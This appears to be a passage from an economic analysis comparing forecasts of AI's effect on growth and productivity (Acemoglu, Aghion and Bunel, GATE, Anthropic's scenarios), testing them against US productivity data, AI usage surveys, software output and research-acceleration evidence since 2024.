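None of these figures is a forecast. GATE's default settings produce growth of 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. Erdil, who worked on GATE, said in *How Close Are We to AGI?*, a March 2025 podcast from the Future of Life Institute, that it is "not really meant to be a predictive model". According to Erdil, it is meant to show what a set of beliefs about AI implies when they are held together. The defaults lead to full automation in 10 to 15 years, but a colleague at Epoch AI has described Erdil as probably the most conservative person there about how soon advanced AI will arrive.

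GATE also fits actual investment badly. In the simulation, the best amount to invest in AI in 2025 is $25 trillion, about fifty times the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners had committed to their Stargate data centres. Potlogea and Ho aren't sure why the gap is so large. The world may be investing far too little in AI, or investors may see obstacles that GATE leaves out.

Two other simplifications affect the growth figures in opposite directions. GATE holds TFP constant and assumes that AI does not speed up research outside AI itself, which lowers the figures by leaving out the idea production in Erdil and Besiroglu's main argument. Epoch AI raises them by assuming that software can eventually replace people in every task without robots. Full automation is therefore an assumption of the model, and the simulation only calculates how soon it arrives and what follows.

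### Bottleneck tasks

The main objection is that some essential tasks are hard to automate, and these bottlenecks limit total output however cheap everything else becomes. For example, a builder who gets architectural drawings for free still needs someone to lay the bricks.

Aghion helped to develop this objection. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2018), Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones treated AI as the latest stage in a long history of automation. According to Erdil and Besiroglu's summary, the paper's model allows both bounded and runaway growth. If AI automates research, growth can rise, and under some conditions output can approach infinity in a finite time, which economists call a singularity. If some essential tasks remain hard to improve, growth can stay limited even when automation is almost complete. In *Job maker or job taker?*, Aghion traces this limit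 to Baumol's insight that growth depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

Aghion's theory therefore allows for much faster growth than Aghion and Bunel estimate, even with the 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points a year that Aghion later added for new ideas.

Charles Jones argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that AI may well accelerate growth, even though US growth has stayed at about 2 percent a year for 150 years. But he expects "weak links", the tasks that limit output even as others get faster, to delay the gains. People have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s, but they are nowhere near 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. He thinks growth will accelerate only after AI has removed the vast majority of these weak links.

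Aghion and Bunel's own assumption, that firms will use AI in 30 percent of tasks, shows how strong the limit can be. Suppose those tasks became completely free, and that every product needed all tasks in fixed proportions. If 100 people each did one of 100 tasks, 30 of them could move to the 70 tasks that still needed people. Each of those tasks would then get 100/70 times as much labour, so output would rise by a factor of

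1/(1 − 0.3) = 1.43

Over a decade this adds about 3.6 percent a year, which is large but not explosive. It is about five times the result of the same calculation using Aghion and Bunel's actual cost saving of 23 percent. So if tasks stay in fixed proportions, better or cheaper AI could raise their estimate at most about fivefold unless it also spread to more tasks. If the 30 displaced people could not move to other tasks, output would not rise.

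Fixed proportions are an extreme case, because people can often substitute what has become cheaper for what has not. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is 0.5 and one task becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to another, people use about 5 percent more of it relative to the other. Erdil and Besiroglu derive a formula for the general case, which gives the results below.

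| Share of tasks that become free | Output multiplied by, fixed proportions | Added growth over ten years (percent a year) | Output multiplied by, elasticity of 0.5 | Added growth over ten years (percent a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 1.4 | 3.6 | 2.0 | 7.4 |
| 50 percent | 2 | 7.2 | 4 | 15 |
| 70 percent | 3.3 | 13 | 11 | 27 |
| 90 percent | 10 | 26 | 100 | 58 |
| 95 percent | 20 | 35 | 400 | 82 |

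Growth of 30 percent a year for a decade would require about 93 percent of tasks to become free if tasks had to be combined in fixed proportions, or about 73 percent if the elasticity of substitution between them were 0.5. The limit on growth disappears only as the share of free tasks approaches 100 percent.

### How the explosive-growth side replies

Erdil and Besiroglu answer that bottlenecks are probably weaker than critics think. They cite estimates that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in the United States is between 0.45 and 0.87. If it is 0.5, automating 90 percent of tasks would multiply output a hundredfold, and growth would be explosive unless the automation took much longer than a decade.

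That evidence is indirect, because substituting capital for labour differs from substituting one task for another. In 2026, Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti used similar evidence to bound the elasticity of substitution between tasks. They assumed a value below 0.5, which makes bottlenecks stronger.

The share of tasks that AI can do probably matters more than the elasticity. If AI automates 90 percent of tasks, growth is close to explosive even when tasks must be combined in fixed proportions. If it automates 30 percent, growth is far from explosive at either elasticity in the table. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that they have no good information on how many tasks will resist cheap automation. They also concede that their formula treats AI's capacity on automated tasks as unlimited, although they estimated that the world's computing hardware in 2023 could run at most about 100 million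 human-equivalent workers.

The speed of automation also matters, and it helps explain how growth in GATE can exceed 20 percent with only 30 percent of tasks automated. With GATE's default elasticity of about 0.6, Erdil and Besiroglu's formula implies that making 30 percent of tasks free would multiply output by about 2.5. Output would grow by between 9 and 10 percent a year if that increase took ten years, and by about 20 percent a year if it took five.

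Potlogea and Ho reply that growth in GATE stays very fast even after they add obstacles. They find it hard to see how anyone can be confident that explosive growth is impossible, though they also reject near-certainty that it will happen. Their results weaken the claim that AI must automate almost everything before growth rises at all, but are less informative about the Baumol effect between products, because GATE models consumer demand very simply.

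### The Anthropic scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, September 2026) covers much of the range between these positions. It compares three scenarios for the US economy in 2030 with an economy that has no AI. The model treats the economy as a set of tasks with an elasticity of 0.5, and the scenarios vary in how many tasks AI can affect, how widely people use it for them, and how much it helps. The paper attaches no probabilities to the scenarios.

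| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect by 2030 | 20 percent | 30 percent | 50 percent |
| Share of that work for which people use AI | 20 percent | 40 percent | 60 percent |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4 percent | 12 percent | 30 percent |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35 percent | 57 percent | 123 percent |
| Share of AI's work that it does without a person | 50 percent | 75 percent | 90 percent |
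| US GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | +1.6 percent | +8.3 percent | +32 percent |
| US GDP growth in the year to 2030 | 2.4 percent | 5.4 percent | 15.4 percent |
| US unemployment rate in 2030 | 3.9 percent | 4.6 percent | 11.9 percent |

Korinek and colleagues also vary how many new tasks appear for people. The modest scenario has one new task for every two that AI automates, the substantial scenario has one for every four, and the extreme scenario has none.

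They group Aghion and Bunel's estimate with the substantial scenario, alongside Goldman Sachs' estimate of 1.5 points a year. This is about right for the total gain, since Aghion and Bunel's converted estimate of about 1.0 point a year adds up to roughly 6 percent over six years, compared with 8.3 percent in the scenario. The timing differs more, because almost all of the scenario's gain comes after 2027, with AI adding 3.4 points a year to GDP growth by 2030.

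The extreme scenario has AI in use for 30 percent of work, the same share that Aghion and Bunel assume. GDP rises much further because productivity on that work more than doubles, and because the gains arrive by 2030 instead of over a decade. Firms also invest heavily, leaving the capital stock 56 percent larger than it would be without AI. Even so, growth reaches only about half the explosive rate. Workers as a group gain almost nothing, because labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent.

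Faster research contributes little in any scenario. AI adds 0.35 point a year to the growth of ideas by 2030 in the extreme scenario, close to Aghion's allowance of 0.3 to 0.4 point, and only 0.09 point in the substantial scenario. Korinek and colleagues explain that physical tasks still hold research back, and that a few years of faster discovery add little to the stock of ideas. Their model also omits some ways better research could speed up automation, so it cannot produce a singularity, and they regard its research effects as a likely lower bound. They also leave out rapid progress in robotics, which is the main reason their scenarios stop at 2030.

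Anthropic, which published *What will our economic future look like?*, makes the Claude AI models and benefits if people expect a lot from AI. The starting value for how many tasks AI affects also comes from data on Claude use. However, the paper presents its inputs for 2030 as assumptions, and readers can change them in an online version. It reports objections from the outside economists who commented on a draft, a group that included Acemoglu. Some saw the extreme scenario as more of a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated effects already visible in the data. More than one thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

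### What economists, forecasters and AI staff expect

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. In every group, the median respondent expects AI to advance substantially by 2030 and US GDP to grow by 2.5 percent a year. Government agencies and private forecasters typically expect 2.0 percent over the medium run and 1.7 percent over the long run. Even the median employee of an AI company expects growth close to that in Anthropic's modest scenario.

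Karger and colleagues also asked experts what would happen if AI advanced rapidly and surpassed people at many cognitive and physical tasks. The experts predicted that US GDP growth would rise to around 4 percent a year, which is roughly double the usual forecast, though the United States has grown that fast before. They also predicted that the share of adults who work or look for work would fall from 62 to 55 percent by 2050, with AI responsible for about half of the fall, or some 10 million jobs.

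Karger and colleagues found that most of the spread in the experts' forecasts comes from disagreement about what highly capable AI would do to the economy. The experts disagree less about how quickly AI will improve.

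## Which forecasts does the evidence since 2024 support?

US labour productivity has grown since 2024 at about the rate that Aghion and Bunel's estimate implies. This supports their estimate only weakly, because growth was fastest before most workers used AI. Data on how people use AI are more informative, and suggest an effect well above Acemoglu's forecast and probably below Aghion and Bunel's. But economists still know little about how much of the time AI saves becomes extra output.

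### Productivity growth since 2024

Output per hour in US businesses outside farming grew by 1.5 percent a year between late 2007 and late 2019, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). If growth had stayed at that rate without AI, Acemoglu's forecast would imply growth of about 1.6 percent a year with AI, Aghion and Bunel's range would imply 2.3 to 2.8 percent, and Goldman Sachs' 2023 study would imply 3.0 percent once about half of businesses use generative AI.

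Actual growth was 3.2 percent in 2024, 2.3 percent in 2025 and 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Over the two years to that quarter it averaged about 2.3 percent, the bottom of Aghion and Bunel's range.

These figures change a good deal as better data arrive. The table shows what the Bureau of Labor Statistics published in March 2026 and how it had revised those numbers by August and again by November.

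| Labour productivity growth (percent) | March 2026 | August 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, annual average | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| Year to the fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025, annualised | 2.8 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| First quarter of 2026, annualised | – | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Second quarter of 2026, annualised | – | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Third quarter of 2026, annualised | – | – | 3.6 |

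The latest figure will probably rise when the bureau revises it on 8 December. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, reports that the estimate of annualized GDP growth in the third quarter has risen to 4.3 percent from the Commerce Department's initial 3.4 percent.

### Is AI the cause?

Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist who directs Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, argued in February 2026 that AI's effect had become visible. He estimated that US productivity grew by 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double its average over the previous decade (Ma 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). In his account, firms first spend heavily on a new technology and on reorganising around it, which holds down measured productivity, and then enter a "harvest phase". He also said that confirming a trend would take several more periods of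 growth.

His estimate was about 0.4 percentage points too high. It relied partly on a sharp cut in the official count of new jobs for 2025, which has held up, and partly on signs that GDP was growing at 3.7 percent in the fourth quarter. The current estimate for that quarter is 0.2 percent.

Jason Furman of Harvard, previously a sceptic, came to agree with Brynjolfsson's view in March, according to Alex Imas's review *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* (2026). Furman cited growth of 2.8 percent over the latest year, and averages of 2.5 percent over two years and 2.2 percent over six. The one-year figure is now 2.4 percent, while the two averages have barely changed.

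The timing fits poorly with AI as the main cause of the faster growth. Growth slowed from 3.2 percent in 2024 to 2.1 percent in the latest year, while AI improved and its use at work spread. Growth has averaged 2.2 percent since late 2019, but the first three of those years came before ChatGPT, so something other than generative AI must explain much of the improvement on the 2010s.

One candidate is companies' spending on building AI. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey 2026) reports that business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7 percent in the third quarter of 2026, and investment in computers and related equipment at 37.4 percent. A new data centre, apart from its imported parts, counts as output as soon as it is built, even if nobody does useful work with it yet. Furman estimated that such investment accounted for roughly 90 percent of US GDP growth in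 the first half of 2025, according to The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*. The same article also points to tighter immigration policy, which raises average output per worker by removing people from less productive industries such as farming and construction.

TFP is a better test of Aghion and Bunel's 0.68 estimate than labour productivity, since it doesn't rise merely because each worker has more equipment. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?*, published in May 2026, finds that labour productivity has risen since 2022 without a comparable gain in TFP. This is only mild evidence against their estimate, because statisticians may miss much of what firms spend on training and reorganisation, and so understate TFP in the early years of a new technology.

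### What growth accounting adds

Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, conclude that AI already has a material effect on US productivity. They measure the contribution of software, which they use as a stand-in for AI, in two parts:

- **Making software.** The industries that produce it account for about 6 percent of the US business economy, and their TFP grew by 5.6 percent a year in 2017–24. This added almost 0.4 point a year to labour productivity growth.
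- **Using software.** Software earns about 7 percent of business income, and the amount of it per hour worked grew by nearly 10 percent a year. This added almost 0.7 point.

The two parts account for about 1.0 percentage point of the 2.0 percent annual growth in labour productivity. In 2012–17, software contributed 0.4 point of the 0.8 percent annual growth. Its contribution therefore rose by about 0.6 point, half of the 1.2-point increase in productivity growth.

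But this counts all software, including payroll systems and video games, and more than half of the period came before ChatGPT's release. Even if AI caused the entire 0.6-point rise, the effect would be smaller than Aghion and Bunel's 0.8 points. In the longer 2025 draft, Bontadini and colleagues acknowledge that further research is needed to show that AI caused the acceleration.

Their projections give more support to Aghion and Bunel's estimate, at least for the United States. They expect AI to add as much as 1 percentage point a year to US labour productivity growth, the same as Aghion and Bunel's converted estimate, but only about 0.3 percentage points in Europe, partly because European firms have been adding software more slowly. If these projections are right, Aghion and Bunel's figure fits the United States better than France.

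David, de Souza and Schommer (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, found in *Firm Growth from the Artificial Intelligence Boom* that an AI patent worth about $270,000 was associated with 0.3 percent higher TFP at the firm five years later. When they added up the firms in each industry, they found no significant effect. This result does little to support or undermine Acemoglu's forecast, because the industry estimates were about as large as those for firms but were too imprecise to distinguish from zero, and the patents date from 1986 to 2019.

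### Why a few years of data cannot settle it

If productivity growth in a typical year differs from its trend by about 1 percentage point, roughly the size of the fall between 2024 and 2025, a three-year average has a standard error of about 0.6 point (1/√3). The usual margin of error is twice that, or about 1.2 points, which is larger than the gap between Acemoglu's forecast and Aghion and Bunel's.

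The two forecasts of AI's effect on labour productivity growth are about 0.1 and 1.0 percentage points a year, and the gap between them would take roughly five years to exceed two standard errors. The gap between the original TFP figures, 0.07 and 0.68, would take about eleven years. In practice the wait would be longer, because AI's effect should be smaller than its ten-year average while firms are still adopting it.

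The choice of baseline is an even bigger problem. Recent growth is about 0.8 percentage points above the 2007–19 average of 1.5 percent, a gap that AI and all other factors together would have to explain. There is almost no gap if the baseline is the average since 1947, 2.2 percent.

The San Francisco Fed notes that the early stages of the 1990s boom produced similarly mixed signals. Its researchers wrote that a period of high growth is usually obvious only in hindsight (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

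### How much work people do with AI

The task formula's inputs are easier to check. Multiplying exposure by the share of exposed tasks worth automating gives the share of work that AI is predicted to affect within ten years. That share is 4.6 percent with Acemoglu's inputs and 30 percent with Aghion and Bunel's.

Americans used generative AI in 5.7 percent of their working hours by mid-2025, up from 4.1 percent in late 2024, according to The Economist. Acemoglu's estimate of the share of work that AI will have made cheaper by the end of the decade therefore looks much too low. The comparison is rough, because an hour in which someone uses AI isn't the same as an hour of work that AI has made cheaper, but usage passed his figure near the start of the decade.

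The share of hours is still far below Aghion and Bunel's 30 percent. It rose by 1.6 percentage points in roughly six to nine months, or 2 to 3 points a year. If that pace continued, the share would reach about 25 to 35 percent by mid-2034. Two surveys are weak evidence for a nine-year projection, but so far use is growing about as fast as Aghion and Bunel's estimate requires.

Counting people or firms gives much higher estimates of AI use than counting hours. In November 2025, 41 percent of American workers used generative AI at work, up from 31 percent a year earlier, but only about 13 percent of working-age adults used it every day. Ivan Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia and found that about 70 percent of firms use AI.

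By that loose count, the ten-year boom in Goldman Sachs' 2023 study should already have begun, yet US productivity growth is well below the 3.0 percent it implies. A stricter count would put the start later, so this is only weak evidence against the study's estimate.

### How much time AI saves

Acemoglu assumed that AI cuts labour costs by 27 percent on the tasks where firms use it, while Aghion and Bunel assumed 40 percent. Newer evidence is closer to Acemoglu's figure. In a review cited by The Economist, Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues put the average productivity gain in real workplaces at 15 to 30 percent. In three trials with nearly 5,000 programmers, Kevin Zheyuan Cui and colleagues found that those with an AI assistant completed 26 percent more proposed code changes.

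The AI evaluation organisation METR found a worse result when it randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on 246 tasks by 16 experienced programmers, who worked on software they knew well. AI made them 19 percent slower, but afterwards they believed it had made them 20 percent faster. The sample is small and the tools date from early 2025, so the slowdown is weak evidence about today's AI. The programmers' misjudgement matters more, because many estimates of AI's effect rely on people's own reports of time saved.

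Putting the newer savings into Aghion and Bunel's formula, and keeping their other inputs, gives:

0.30 × 0.15 × 0.57 = 2.6 percent over ten years

0.30 × 0.30 × 0.57 = 5.1 percent over ten years

The result is about 0.26 to 0.51 percentage points of TFP growth a year, or 0.4 to 0.8 points of labour productivity growth. This is several times Acemoglu's forecast and within the OECD's 2024 range. It may be too low, since most of the workplace studies tested models much weaker than today's.

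### How much of the saved time becomes output

The Economist made a similar calculation for a single year. If AI makes people 15 to 30 percent more productive in an extra 1.6 percent of working hours, it adds 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points to productivity growth. The magazine calls this estimate "almost certainly too generous", because workers may spend the time they save on less valuable work or on correcting poor AI output.

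Economists at the St. Louis Fed calculated in 2025 that reported time savings could have raised US labour productivity by as much as 1.1 to 1.3 percent since ChatGPT's release. Acemoglu's forecast, converted to labour productivity, is a gain of about 1.0 percent over ten years. If even half of the reported savings became output, AI would have produced more than half of that gain in about three years.

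Two surveys of firms support an effect between Acemoglu's estimate and Aghion and Bunel's. Salomé Baslandze and colleagues asked nearly 750 financial executives about AI, and calculated from their answers that it raised labour productivity in 2025 by about 0.8 percent in finance and high-skill services and 0.4 percent in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services. The executives believed the gains were considerably larger. In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, over 80 percent of firms reported no effect on productivity in the previous three years, but executives expected a gain of 1.4 percent over the next three, or just under 0.5 percentage points a year. Baslandze and colleagues' figures for 2025 deserve more weight, because executives' expectations are a poor guide.

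Data on workers' pay are less encouraging. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys to official records for 25,000 Danish workers in occupations that AI affects. They found no effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release, and could rule out effects above 2 percent. This is only indirect evidence about productivity, because the records would not show the extra output of a worker who produced more in the same hours for the same pay.

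### The case of software

Programmers took up AI early and use it heavily, so AI's effect on output should appear in software sooner than in most industries. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. Downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Demirer also co-wrote the 2023 experimental study that found the 55.8 percent gain Aghion and Bunel used.

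Bottleneck tasks can explain a gap of this size. Someone still has to decide what to build, review the code and test it. Suppose that coding became 2.8 times as fast, that nothing else sped up, and that each release needed all these tasks in fixed proportions. If coding originally took 36 percent of the time, output would rise by a factor of

1/(0.64 + 0.36/2.8) = 1.3

That matches the 30 percent rise in releases.

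This result undermines Aghion and Bunel's exposure figure of 60 percent, which comes from grading whole occupations. That method would count a programmer's job as fully exposed, although most of the work in this example is no faster than before. The study therefore gives fairly strong support to the narrower, task-based measures that Acemoglu and the OECD economists use. It is also consistent with the task formula itself, which applies the saving only to the tasks that AI speeds up.

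A 30 percent rise in releases would still be a large gain for one industry. Flat downloads suggest the extra programs are worth less to users than the existing ones, so the gain in economic value is probably smaller than 30 percent.

### Is AI speeding up research?

Aghion now expects faster idea production to add 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points to annual growth. The clearest sign of faster research comes from AI companies. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks most of the speed-up probably comes from AI's help with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the estimate.

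This is good evidence that AI can speed up its own improvement, which is one step in the argument for explosive growth. It is much weaker evidence for explosive growth itself, which also requires AI to take over nearly all other work. The more likely result over the next decade is that AI will become cheaper and capable of more tasks sooner than any of the 2024 forecasts assumed. This is another reason to doubt Acemoglu's assumption of constant costs.

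Mathematics shows how far AI can go where research has few physical bottlenecks. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). A computer can check such a proof, so nobody has to run an experiment or build anything. The proofs of 2026 therefore support the claim that AI can produce important new ideas, but they provide little evidence for or against any GDP forecast.

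Most science depends more on experiments. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom, who said AI saves them an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 percent said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later stages such as testing.

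If a scientist saves seven hours of a 40-hour week and spends them on more research, output per scientist rises by about a fifth. US businesses' TFP grew by about 0.9 percent a year in 2017–24. If all of that growth came from research and rose by the same fifth, AI would add, by this rough calculation, just under 0.2 percentage points a year, about half of Aghion's latest figure. The growing backlogs suggest that the true effect is smaller for now, although AI that could also run experiments would remove part of that limit.
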